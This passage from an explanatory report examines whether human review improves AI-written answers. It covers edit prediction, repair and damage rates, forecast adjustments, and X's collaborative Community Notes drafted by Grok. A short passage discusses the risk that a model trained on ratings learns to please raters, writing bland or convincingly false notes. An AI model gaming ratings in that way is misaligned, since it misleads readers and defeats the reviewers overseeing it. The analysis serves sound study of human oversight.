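The deletions are still useful for training. A correct explanation that is too complicated for a first-year student is a bad answer on a first-year forum, and the model should learn to write a simpler one without learning that the mathematics was false. The reason field in the record makes it possible to separate these two kinds of correction. Developers could use factual corrections to train the model for everyone and keep matters of style in each reviewer's own instructions. Keystroke logs, which researchers have collected from people editing AI-written abstracts, record the order of the changes but not the reasons for them.

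Training a model on answers that reviewers left unchanged can also reinforce mistakes, because a reviewer who misses an error and approves the answer has labelled a wrong answer as right.

### Predicting which answers need editing

Past edits can also help a system decide what to send for review. Suppose a help desk's AI writes ten answers at a time, but the staff can check only five. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, studied how to choose the five. The system can fail by sending the staff an answer they would leave unchanged, or by skipping one they would have changed. Mirrokni and colleagues set a budget for reviews and a limit on the share of them that end in no change. They prove that the way to miss the fewest edits is then to review an answer when

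p > α + βc

Here p is the probability that a reviewer would change the answer, and c is the time needed to review it, in minutes. α and β are the same for every answer, and β is zero if the budget for review time is large enough not to matter. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.02 per minute, an answer that takes five minutes to check is worth reviewing when p is above 0.4. A mathematical derivation that takes 20 minutes to check is worth reviewing only when p is above 0.7.

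In practice, nobody knows p in advance, so a program estimates it and improves the estimate after each review. The program raises α when reviewers leave too many answers unchanged and lowers it when they change most of them. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that the average share of unnecessary reviews exceeds the chosen limit by at most (1 + γ)/(γT), where T is the number of rounds and γ controls how quickly α moves. Their main experiments used 250 rounds and a γ of 0.1, so the excess could be at most 4.4 percentage points.

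That guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it holds even if the program guesses p at random or sends nothing for review. No similar guarantee covers the errors the program misses.

How many it misses therefore depends on how well it estimates p. The researchers tested this on answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a model Meta released in 2024, to four sets of mathematics, science and factual questions. Llama got between 44% and 73% right, depending on the set. A program less than a thousandth of Llama's size learned to estimate p from the reviews. On all four sets, the answers this program skipped needed editing less often than those skipped when Llama chose which answers to review.

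The experiment, however, used an answer key instead of real reviewers, and an answer "needed editing" if it was wrong according to the key. A person who checked 200 of these labels agreed with 96.5% of them, but could also see the key. The experiment is good evidence that a small program can help find wrong answers to questions with definite answers, but it gives little idea of whether the program could predict that an instructor will delete a correct answer for being too complicated. Mirrokni and colleagues also didn't test whether training on the corrections would improve the AI.

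Another limitation is that the program gets feedback only on the answers it sends for review. If it learns that the AI is reliable on refunds and stops sending those answers, it will get no corrections when a change in the refund policy makes them wrong. Sending a small random sample as well would expose such errors, but would add some unnecessary reviews.

### Learning from community ratings

A model could learn from many people's ratings instead of one reviewer's edits. On the social network X, users can propose a "Community Note" that adds context to a misleading post, and other users rate whether the note is helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting AI models write notes too and training them on the ratings. Three of the paper's nine authors work on Community Notes at X. The paper sets out a research plan and reports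 no experiments of its own.

Rewarding the notes with the most approval would favour whichever political side had more raters. X's system instead looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It models each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous the rater is. The product f_u · f_n is the part of the rating that comes from how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score.

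Suppose 80% of raters are on the left and 20% on the right, and a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Everyone on the left rates the first note helpful and everyone on the right rates it unhelpful, so its average is 0.8. On each side, 70% of raters find a second note helpful, so its average is 0.7. If μ and i_u are zero and the viewpoints are +1 and −1, the first note's score is 0.5, because the raters' viewpoints account for the rest of its average. The second note's score is 0.7, so it ranks higher despite its lower average.

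Li and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note. The system would calculate the draft's helpfulness score from those predictions and adjust the AI writer to produce notes that score higher. They call this Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. One person's taste would have much less influence than it does when a model learns from a single instructor's edits. A rating doesn't show what to change, though, so they also suggest letting raters explain their votes in writing. The AI could use the explanations to revise the note immediately, and developers could use them later for training.

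The AI could learn to please raters instead of informing them. A model trained only to get high ratings may settle on bland notes that offend nobody, so Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes with a new style or approach. A more serious risk is that the AI becomes good at writing false notes that sound neutral and well sourced. Requiring raters on the left and right to agree wouldn't catch these, because people on both sides can believe the same plausible mistake. Li and colleagues propose having one AI attack each note's sources and reasoning while another defends them, so that raters can judge the note on more than how convincing it sounds.

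## How can one tell whether revision improved an answer?

If a system stores each answer before and after review, an independent grader can count how many answers the reviewers corrected and how many they made wrong. For example, an AI on a calculus forum might answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The instructor reviews all 100, corrects 10 wrong answers, and introduces mistakes into 4 right ones. The forum now has 86 right answers, a gain of six, but a grader who counted only the corrections would report a gain of ten.

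The *repair rate* is the share of wrong first versions that review corrects, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. The *damage rate* is the share of right first versions that review makes wrong, here 4 out of 80, or 5%.

### The break-even point

Let a be the probability that the first version is right, c the repair rate and d the damage rate. A reviewed answer is right if the AI was right and the reviewer did no damage, or if the AI was wrong and the reviewer repaired the mistake. So

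accuracy after review = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting the AI's own accuracy, a, gives the change that review makes:

change = (1 − a)c − ad

This is positive only when

a < c/(c + d)

With a repair rate of 0.5 and a damage rate of 0.05, the break-even point is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. At a = 0.80, revision raises accuracy to 0.86, as on the forum. Suppose the forum switches to a better AI that gets 95 answers in 100 right. At the same rates, the instructor repairs half of the 5 wrong answers and damages 5% of the 95 right ones, so accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.9275.

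*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same formula to language models that reconsider their own answers. No people took part, so the rates don't carry over to human reviewers, but the counts show how much the starting accuracy matters. The table covers three of the models. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about short passages, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

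| Model and test | Right before | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even point | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.6% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | 88.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | 87.6% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger one's rate, but it still gained over 25 points because it had so few right answers to begin with. The larger one started above its break-even accuracy and lost about a point. Olmo corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers than either Llama model, but it gained because it rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one.

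Adding more rounds of review doesn't get round the limit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, prove that if the two rates stay the same in every round, accuracy after t rounds is

B + (1 − c − d)^t × (a − B)

where B is the break-even point, c/(c + d). In the forum example, an AI that starts at 80% goes to 86%, then 88.7%, and creeps up towards 91%. One that starts at 95% drops to 92.8%, then 91.7%, and sinks towards the same 91%. The curve fitted well when Yang and colleagues had language models correct themselves over five rounds. It would probably fit human reviewers less well, because an error subtle enough to get past one instructor may also get past the next. The repair rate would then fall from round to round.

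### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the repair and damage rates stay the same when the AI improves, but they may change. A better model may make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving mainly the subtle ones. Suppose the forum's new AI is right 90% of the time. At the old rates, review would raise that to 90.5%. But if the instructor can repair only 30% of the remaining errors, the break-even point drops to about 86%, and review lowers accuracy to 88.5%. An operator who measured the rates on last year's model would wrongly expect review to help.

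The formula also treats every answer as either right or wrong, so replacing a correct but overcomplicated reply with a simpler one would count as no change.

It also treats all errors as equally serious. A reviewer who fixes ten wrong dates but introduces four wrong drug doses makes the answers more accurate overall but more dangerous. Zhang suggests weighting damage by a factor λ, which moves the break-even point to c/(c + λd). If damage counts three times as much as repair, the forum's break-even point falls from 91% to 77%, and reviewing an AI that is right 80% of the time is no longer worthwhile. Zhang weights the two equally in the experiments.

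### Reviewing only some answers

The *review rate*, r, is the share of first versions that any reviewer examines. If reviewers check a random sample, accuracy across all the answers becomes

a + r[(1 − a)c − ad]

If an instructor checks a random fifth of the answers from the AI that is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises by 1.2 points to 81.2%, a fifth of the gain from checking them all. If checking every answer would lower accuracy, checking a random sample would also lower it, but by less.

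Reviewing only doubtful answers can make better use of the instructor's time. If a program picks out 20 of the 100 answers, and only half of those are right, the instructor repairs 5 and damages 0.5 on average, assuming the same repair and damage rates. The net gain of 4.5 is three-quarters of the gain from reviewing all 100, for a fifth of the work. At five minutes per review, each extra right answer takes the instructor about 22 minutes instead of 83.

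Selection matters even more with the AI that is right 95% of the time. Reviewing everything lowered its accuracy to 92.75%, but if a program selects 10 answers for review and 3 of them are wrong, accuracy rises to about 96.2%. An answer is worth reviewing when its own probability of being right is below the break-even point.

This calculation assumes that doubtful answers are as easy to repair as any others. They may be harder, because a question that confuses the AI may also confuse the reviewer. Zhang tested selective revision on language models by training programs to predict, from the first answer alone, whether a second attempt would help. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but reached 86.0% when a program chose which answers to revise. On a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised another model's accuracy from 56.1% to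 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls the selection results exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every program was tested on new questions. Still, the results show why selective review should be compared both with no review and with reviewing everything.

### Planted errors and known-correct answers

To use the formula, an operator needs values for c and d. The forum could add 50 answers with deliberate mistakes to the instructor's queue, along with several hundred answers that experts have confirmed. The repair rate is the share of planted mistakes that the instructor corrects, and the damage rate is the share of confirmed answers that the instructor makes wrong. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argues that every high-risk use of AI in the European Union needs a test of whether people can use good advice and whether they can ignore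 or correct bad advice.

The planted mistakes have to resemble the AI's real ones, so it is safest to take them from stored examples of its past errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes gave correct output, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A test that used only visible failures would therefore overstate the repair rate, and asking reviewers how well they had done would be no more reliable.

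Reviewers may also become more suspicious if half the answers in the queue are wrong, so planted errors should be about as common as real ones. This makes the test long, because if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a queue needs 1,000 answers to include 50 wrong ones. Even then, a measured repair rate of 50% could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. On a publish-then-review forum, the operator must also keep the planted answers away from students.

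Suspicion matters because a reviewer can catch more errors simply by doubting everything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach the problem through signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to raise the alarm. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is

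z(share of wrong answers flagged) − z(share of right answers flagged)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Consider two reviewers of yes-or-no answers, where flagging an answer means reversing it. The relaxed reviewer flags 50% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, for a sensitivity of 1.64. The suspicious reviewer flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, for a sensitivity of 1.68. They are almost equally good at spotting errors.

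However, they affect accuracy very differently. If the AI is right half the time, the relaxed reviewer raises accuracy to 72.5% and the suspicious one to 80%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the relaxed reviewer raises accuracy to 86%, but the suspicious one repairs 16 of every 100 answers and damages another 16, leaving accuracy unchanged. Similarly, Zhang found that telling language models more forcefully to switch their answers to BoolQ questions increased damage more than repair.

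With longer answers, a reviewer may spot an error but fail to fix it. An instructor, for example, may notice that a proof is wrong and replace it with another wrong proof. The record should therefore show both whether the reviewer found the error and whether the revised answer was right, because the two failures have different remedies. An instructor who misses errors may need more time or a better display of the evidence, while one who finds them but can't fix them may need to pass the question to someone else.

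The conditions of the test also affect the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed interfaces, too little time and lapses of attention among the reasons people miss faults. A repair rate measured in a quiet room may not hold for an instructor facing 60 questions the night before an exam.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

Planted errors show how well people review, but not whether they would do better without the AI's answer. EDPS (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a person to an automated decision doesn't in itself ensure a better outcome. Testing whether revision helps requires comparing answers to the same questions from the AI alone, from people working unaided, and from people revising the AI's answers.

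A university with 600 calculus questions and 30 instructors could run the comparison this way. The AI writes one answer to each question, and the system locks it before anyone sees it. For each question, the university randomly assigns one instructor to write an answer from scratch and another to revise the AI's. Each instructor writes 20 answers and revises 20 others, but never does both for the same question, because seeing the AI's answer would influence the one they write from scratch.

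The university then has 1,800 answers to grade. The graders see them in random order, without labels or names. Otherwise, a grader who trusts instructors may forgive a slip in a revised answer that they would have marked down in the AI's. Hiding the source completely is difficult, because an AI's answers may be recognisably longer or more neatly laid out, but graders can record where they think each answer came from. If they guess right no more often than chance, the blinding has worked.

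A university that can't produce three answers to every question could randomly assign 200 different questions to each arm. The comparison would still be fair but much less precise, because one arm might get more of the hard questions by chance.

The number of questions matters in either design. In the opening example, review repaired 10 answers and damaged 4. If review were equally likely to repair or damage an answer, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 18% of the time. With 500 questions and the same rates, review would repair 50 answers and damage 20, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials.

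The university also needs to record how long each instructor takes. If revised answers are no more accurate than unaided ones but take half the time, revision may still be worthwhile. On a forum that publishes answers before reviewing them, the accuracy of the final text overstates the benefit to students who read the answer before it was corrected.

### How a comparison can mislead

Operators often rely on ordinary records instead of running an experiment. The most common mistake is to compare accuracy on different sets of questions. Suppose a help desk sends only its most doubtful AI answers to staff. Half of these are right before review and 70% afterwards, while 95% of the answers that skip review are right. Comparing 70% with 95% suggests that review does harm, even though it raised the accuracy of the reviewed answers by 20 percentage points. The same mistake can make either people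 or AI look better, depending on who gets the easy questions.

*Regression to the mean* can make useless revision look effective. It is the tendency of items picked for a bad score to score better next time, even if nothing has changed. Imagine a forum with 300 answers that all deserve 6 out of 10. Graders are inconsistent, and each answer is equally likely to get 4, 6 or 8. About 100 answers get a 4, and the forum sends those for revision. If the reviewers change nothing of substance and new graders mark the answers, the average will still rise to about 6, because the first graders were unusually harsh on those answers.

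The forum can correct for this by leaving a random half of the low-scoring answers unrevised. If new graders give the unrevised half an average of 6 and the revised half 6.5, revision raised the average by half a point, not two and a half.

Picking the best of several versions creates another false gain. If three instructors each revise an answer and each has an independent 80% chance of getting it right, there is a 99.2% chance that at least one of them will. A report that counts only the best revision will show near-perfect accuracy, but readers won't get that accuracy unless someone can tell which version is best without the answer key. The best of three AI attempts would look just as impressive. Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing a version before anyone grades it.

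Counting edits or approvals requires no grading, but as with the ECG reports and Caddy's answers, neither count shows whether review improved the answers. In business forecasting, many revisions can bring little improvement. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that staff at four large companies adjusted their computers' forecasts too much. Unlike most written answers, a sales forecast can eventually be graded without dispute, because the company learns how much it sold.

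### Forecast value added

Many companies use software to forecast how much of each product they will sell. Demand planners then raise or lower the forecast if they know of something it leaves out, such as a coming promotion. The software's forecast is the first version, and the planner's adjustment is the revision.

*Forecast value added* is the change in forecasting performance due to a particular step or person. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) recommends calculating it from records of the computer's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales for each product and week. Gilliland also includes a very simple forecast for comparison, usually that sales will be the same as in the last period.

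In Gilliland's example, the no-change forecast misses actual sales by 50% on average, the computer's forecast by 40% and the planners' final forecast by 42%. The software therefore reduces the error by 10 percentage points, but the planners' revisions raise it by 2. An average can hide useful adjustments to particular products, so Gilliland recommends looking at the spread as well as the average. Small differences may also be due to chance.

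At Newell Rubbermaid, an analysis found that the software improved on the no-change forecast by 5 points, and that people's overrides then reduced that gain by 2 points. Tempur-Pedic, a mattress company, stopped requiring salespeople to adjust every forecast and instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner". This reduced the number of changes they made only because they had to.

Gilliland worked for SAS, which sells forecasting software. In a critique on the website of Lokad, another software company, Doherty (2024) argues that a more accurate forecast isn't necessarily worth more money. A two-point improvement may matter a lot for fresh fish but hardly at all for paper clips. Forecast value added also doesn't include a baseline for people forecasting unaided, so it can't show whether planners would forecast better without seeing the computer's figure.

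### Sixty thousand sales forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared the accuracy of more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies before and after planners adjusted them. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

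An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives detailed figures for three manufacturers and a retailer. The manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer adjusted 8% in one product group and 14% in another. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual sales, leaving out the most extreme cases. An adjustment was in the wrong direction if, for example, a planner raised the forecast and sales were then below the computer's figure.

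| Adjustment | Number | Error before | Error after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

The most likely explanation is optimism. Planners expected promotions to sell more than they did, and when they had bad news they usually cut the forecast by too little. Another reason for the retailer's figures is that its staff often confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock. Some of their "forecasts" were therefore deliberately high, and it is a little unfair to measure those against actual sales.

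One proposed remedy was to halve every adjustment. On data held back for testing, this reduced the manufacturers' error on upward adjustments from 42.5% to 38.1%, but raised it on downward ones from 29.8% to 49.3%. Planners had made their upward adjustments too large, but their downward ones were already too small, so halving those made the forecasts worse.

Each comparison uses two forecasts of the same sales, so regression to the mean doesn't distort it. At these companies, the software could flag a product with a recent large error for planners to review. The error would probably have been smaller the next month anyway, but a before-and-after comparison would have made it look as if the planners had caused the improvement.

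Whether revision appears to help depends on how one measures error. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, examined 4,779 adjusted forecasts from one of the manufacturers. The average percentage error, excluding the most extreme cases, rose from 34.5% to 37.2%, so the adjustments seemed to do harm. But the median percentage error, the middle value when the errors are ranked, fell from 25.0% to 20.0%.

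Percentages exaggerate errors when sales are low. If a company predicts 100 sales and makes 10, it is wrong by 90 units, or 900%, but if it predicts 10 and makes 100, the same 90-unit error is only 90%. The worst upward adjustments tended to come when sales turned out low, so measuring errors in percentages made them look especially bad.

Davydenko and Fildes prefer to measure errors in units. For each product, they divide the average error after adjustment by the average error before it. They then combine these ratios with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios and takes a root, and they give more weight to products with more forecasts. If adjustments halve the error for one product and double it for another with the same number of forecasts, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their geometric mean is 1, meaning no overall change, while their ordinary average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests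 harm.

By this measure, adjustments reduced error by 10% overall. Downward adjustments reduced it by 29% and upward ones by 4%, even though the average percentage error for upward ones rose from 31.0% to 40.6%. The manufacturers' upward adjustments in the earlier table may therefore have been less harmful than they look. Anyone who tried several measures and reported only their favourite could have argued either side from the same forecasts, so researchers need to choose their measure before they see the results.

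## What happened when X let people revise AI-written notes?

Researchers can use actual sales to check whether a planner improved a forecast, but they have no similar test for whether someone improved a correction to a social media post. On X, they have mostly had to rely on other users' ratings of each correction. After X let people suggest changes to AI-written corrections, the last versions were rated higher than the first. But these corrections reached the public much less often than ones written by a person or an AI alone.

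### How a note reaches the public

Community Notes began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers, whom X calls contributors, write and rate the notes. At first, only other contributors can see a proposed note. They rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". If enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful, everyone can see it under the post. According to X, its staff can't edit notes.

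The scoring uses the formula given earlier. A note with enough support from both sides gets the status "Helpful", and one that fails gets "Not Helpful". Until a note gets either status, it is marked "Needs More Ratings". Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes for its owner, SpaceXAI, put the practical minimum at about 10 ratings for Helpful and 5 for Not Helpful in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

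Most notes never get a verdict. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, published in June 2026 by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers September 2025 to March 2026. In that period, 79.5% of human-written notes were still waiting for more ratings. Some had plenty of ratings but remained in that status under the scoring system because their support came mainly from one political side.

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Outside developers can now run programs that find posts, write notes and submit them for rating. X labels these notes as AI-generated, and they need the same approval as any other note. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

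### From request to revised note

Those AI writers work alone until contributors rate their notes. On 5 February 2026, X began testing Collaborative Notes, in which contributors can also tell the AI what to change. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) identifies the AI as Grok, the model that X users already send questions to in replies to posts.

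Suppose a post shows a flooded airport and claims that the video is from yesterday. A contributor requests a note. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, describe what happens next:

1. The system collects the post, the replies, any pictures or video, and any existing notes. Grok checks the claim and its sources and drafts a note saying that the video is from 2024.
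2. Automatic checks reject drafts that aren't in English, contain spam, have an unusual style or seem inaccurate to a language model. If a draft fails, the system tries again, up to ten times.
3. Contributors rate the draft. They can also write a suggestion, such as replacing a link to a blog with a news report from the time.
4. Once the draft has at least five ratings, the system can score it and give it a status.
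5. The system considers whether the story has changed, whether to adopt any suggestions, and whether a new version would differ enough to be worth publishing. It replaces a Not Helpful note fairly readily, but it rarely replaces a Helpful one unless the note turns out to be inaccurate.
6. After two weeks without a change, the status locks.

The design combines three of the patterns described earlier. It holds the draft back from the public, lets users vote on it and has the AI rewrite it from their comments. Contributors learn whether Grok used their suggestion and why. The system stores each version as a separate note, which preserves the first version for researchers, but the new version starts with no ratings, even if Grok changed only one link.

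At launch, few people could take part. Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (6 February 2026) reports that only "top writers" could request a collaborative note, and only on posts in English. Top writers made up 3.5% of active human writers in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. Contributors needed a Writing Impact of at least 2 to suggest a change. This score rises when raters find a contributor's own notes helpful.

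X later opened suggestions to any contributor who can write notes and whose Writing Impact isn't negative. It also lowered the requirement for requests to a Writing Impact of 5. De and colleagues, whose data run to 5 May 2026, give that requirement as 10, so their results come from a more restricted system than the current one.

### What contributors asked Grok to change

De and colleagues collected every collaborative note from the first three months. The data included 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, or about 1.8 per post, and 211,850 ratings and suggestions, of which about one in twenty was a suggestion. Two of the researchers developed categories from a sample of 100 suggestions, and GPT-5.5 sorted the rest. Its labels for the purpose of a suggestion agreed well with the two researchers' labels.

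| Type of suggestion | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge to a claim in the note | The full clip shows that she meant something else | 40.1% |
| Comment on policy or on whether the post needs a note | "Note not needed" | 21.4% |
| Request for more context | Explain the difference between net worth and cash | 15.7% |
| Criticism of a source | Wikipedia isn't reliable enough | 7.3% |
| Value judgement | An insult or a moral opinion | 6.7% |
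| Objection to AI | "Stop doing AI notes" | 4.8% |
| Wording or layout | Put the sources on a new line | 4.1% |

Grok adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the suggestions about wording or layout, but only 4% of the objections to AI and 1.2% of the value judgements. This is mostly desirable, because Grok can use a complaint about Wikipedia to guide its search but can't do anything with an insult. Nearly half of all suggestions (48.8%) contained nothing anyone could check.

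These adoption rates depend on another AI judgement. De and colleagues gave Grok the old version, the new version and the suggestion, and asked whether the new version had adopted the suggestion. They used the same instructions as X, including to answer "no" if in doubt, so the rates may be slightly low. They report no human check of these particular labels.

Rewriting a note can't address the second most common type of suggestion, that the post doesn't need a note. R Street Institute found the same complaint about notes from X's other AI writers. Raters chose "note not needed" in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. The right response there is to withdraw the note, and a system that responds to criticism by writing another version may waste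 more of the raters' time.

### Did the notes get better?

De and colleagues measured each version by its helpfulness score, the term i_n in the earlier formula. On average, the last version scored statistically significantly higher than the first (p < 0.001). The best version also scored higher than the first, but picking the best of several versions would produce a gain even if the scores varied at random.

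The researchers conclude that human feedback made the notes more helpful. This is plausible, since replacing a weak source or correcting a date should improve a note. But the scores also influence which notes the system revises and when it stops revising them, and this alone could make the last version look better than the first.

Because the system replaces poorly rated notes more readily, regression to the mean would raise their scores even if rewriting changed nothing. The stopping rule can add to this rise. If each version scored 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 depending only on who happened to rate it, and the system kept replacing a note until a version scored 0.3, the last version would always have the top score even though it was no better than the others.

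X's actual rule is looser, so the effect should be smaller. Grok sometimes revises a note because the story has changed, and many notes lock without ever becoming Helpful. Still, X's system tends to leave successful notes alone, so a chain of revisions is more likely to end on a lucky score. The significance test doesn't rule out either effect. It shows the rise is unlikely to be due to chance in this sample, but the way the system selects notes could still explain it.

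A regression in the same study gives some indication of how much the scores move around. De and colleagues examined 285 cases in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion and both the old and new versions had a score. The coefficient for the old version's score was −0.67, so if one note scored 0.3 higher than another before revision, its change in score tended to be about 0.2 lower, leaving the two about 0.1 apart.

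De and colleagues attribute this to worse notes having more room to improve, but luck in the scores would produce the same pattern. The coefficient would be about −1 if the scores were pure luck, because the old score would not help predict the new one. It would be 0 if luck played no part and revision helped good and bad notes equally. A coefficient of −0.67 could therefore reflect a lot of luck, Grok improving the worst notes most, or some of each.

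The quality of individual notes also rose and fell from version to version. Notes with seven or more versions improved more overall than those with two or three, which De and colleagues take as evidence that sustained revision works. But the number of versions was not randomly assigned. A post that attracts many knowledgeable contributors may get both more revisions and a better note, without the number of revisions being the cause.

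### Different raters for each version

Another difficulty is that different people rated the first and last versions. On posts with at least two versions, only 40.9% of the people who rated the first also rated the second. Only 30.5% of the original raters rated the third version, and 21.7% rated the fifth.

The scoring formula partly corrects for the change of raters by adjusting for each rater's generosity and viewpoint, but it can't adjust for every reason that people return. For example, X notifies contributors when Grok adopts their suggestion, and they may be more likely to come back and approve a note they helped write. Comparing only people who rated both versions would avoid the change of raters, but it would make this problem worse.

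X could avoid both problems by resubmitting a random half of the poorly rated drafts unchanged, as if they were new versions, and having contributors who hadn't seen the drafts rate both halves.

### Which suggestions helped most?

The same regression estimated how much more a note's score rose when Grok had adopted at least one suggestion of a given type, after allowing for the old score and the total number of suggestions. Adopting at least one challenge to a claim was associated with an extra rise of 0.085. If a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, this is very roughly equivalent to 8 or 9 in every 100 raters switching from unhelpful to helpful.

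Challenges to a note's main claim, comments on policy (0.086) and comments on wording or layout (0.081) had practically the same estimated association with improvement, although De and colleagues single out the first as having the greatest impact. It would be surprising if moving a link to a new line helped as much as correcting a false claim. Raters may care a great deal about presentation, or contributors may suggest changes to the layout only when a note is already close to acceptable. Requests for context and criticisms of sources had no statistically significant association with improvement, although Grok adopted criticisms of sources more often than suggestions about layout.

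Who made the suggestion also seemed to matter. Suggestions from people who had rated more collaborative notes than most were associated with an extra rise of 0.037. Those from people with extreme political leanings were associated with a rise 0.034 smaller. Joining Community Notes earlier made no clear difference, and neither did earning the right to write notes.

All of these estimates are shaky. They are based on 285 revisions, about 3% of the roughly 8,500 made to notes on the 10,600 posts. Grok had adopted a human suggestion in all 285, so the regression compares adopted suggestions with one another and can't show how the notes would have done if Grok had revised them without human suggestions.

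### Why did so few reach the public?

Whatever revision added, it rarely got a note published. De and colleagues compared collaborative notes with other notes written after the feature began:

| Type of note | Reached Helpful status | Median number of raters | Average number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 | 25.7 |
| AI-written | 14.1% | 12 | 33.1 |
| Human-written | 9.0% | 23 | 75.6 |

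Collaborative notes did worse on every topic, although the gap was smaller for fitness, science and technology. Those rated Helpful or Not Helpful also took longer to get that verdict, counting from the first version, and a late correction misses many people who have already seen the post.

Part of the gap could come from counting each version of a note separately. A post whose fourth version succeeds would then count as one success and three failures. If the 1.8% is a share of all 19,146 versions, about 345 of them became Helpful. If each of those was on a different post, at most 3.3% of the 10,600 posts had a successful collaborative note. Counting by post would narrow the gap but not come close to closing it.

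The shortage of raters matters much more. The median collaborative note had only five raters, counting everyone who rated any version. A note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful, so at least half of the collaborative notes had practically no chance of reaching the public, however good they were. Each revision makes the shortage worse because it resets the count. If eight people rate a draft and Grok rewrites it, about three of them will return to rate the new version, which will then need seven more raters to reach ten.

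De and colleagues suggest two reasons for the shortage. Some contributors dislike working with AI, as the objections show, and others may think they are expected to submit a suggestion as well as a rating. Those who took part were unusually committed. They had rated an average of 936 notes each, compared with 252 for people rating other notes, and 83.3% had earned the right to write notes themselves. They also tended to be more politically polarised, which may make agreement across viewpoints harder.

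But a shortage of raters may not be the only explanation. Collaborative notes also had the lowest average helpfulness scores, and only notes with ratings get a score. Either the notes were less helpful or they were on posts where raters were less likely to agree.

### Were the posts harder?

The posts were probably different, since 76.5% of the 10,600 posts with a collaborative note had no other note. Under the ordinary request system, when enough users ask for a note on a post, top writers see an alert and can choose to write one (*Request a Note*, 2025). Writers may have passed over a post that still has no ordinary note. The post may be obscure, in which case few people will rate the note, the claim may be hard to check, or the post may not need a note.

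De and colleagues leave open whether these posts were harder. One way to find out would be to compare the notes within each of the remaining 23.5% of posts, about 2,500, which had a collaborative note and at least one other. The notes being compared would then at least deal with the same claim.

Among posts where a collaborative note became Helpful, 65.9% had no other Helpful note, so without the collaborative note, readers would usually have seen no correction. De and colleagues therefore describe collaborative notes as complementary to other notes. That is a fair description of the collaborative notes that succeeded, although there weren't many.

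### How strong is the AI-written baseline?

The 14.1% success rate for AI-written notes doesn't show that X should leave Grok's drafts alone, given the longer record of AI writers.

The R Street Institute examined 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts and found that 18.0% were rated Helpful, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes were rated Helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones. AI notes got verdicts about as quickly as human notes (a median of 6.0 hours compared with 6.3), and raters were less likely to call them biased or speculative.

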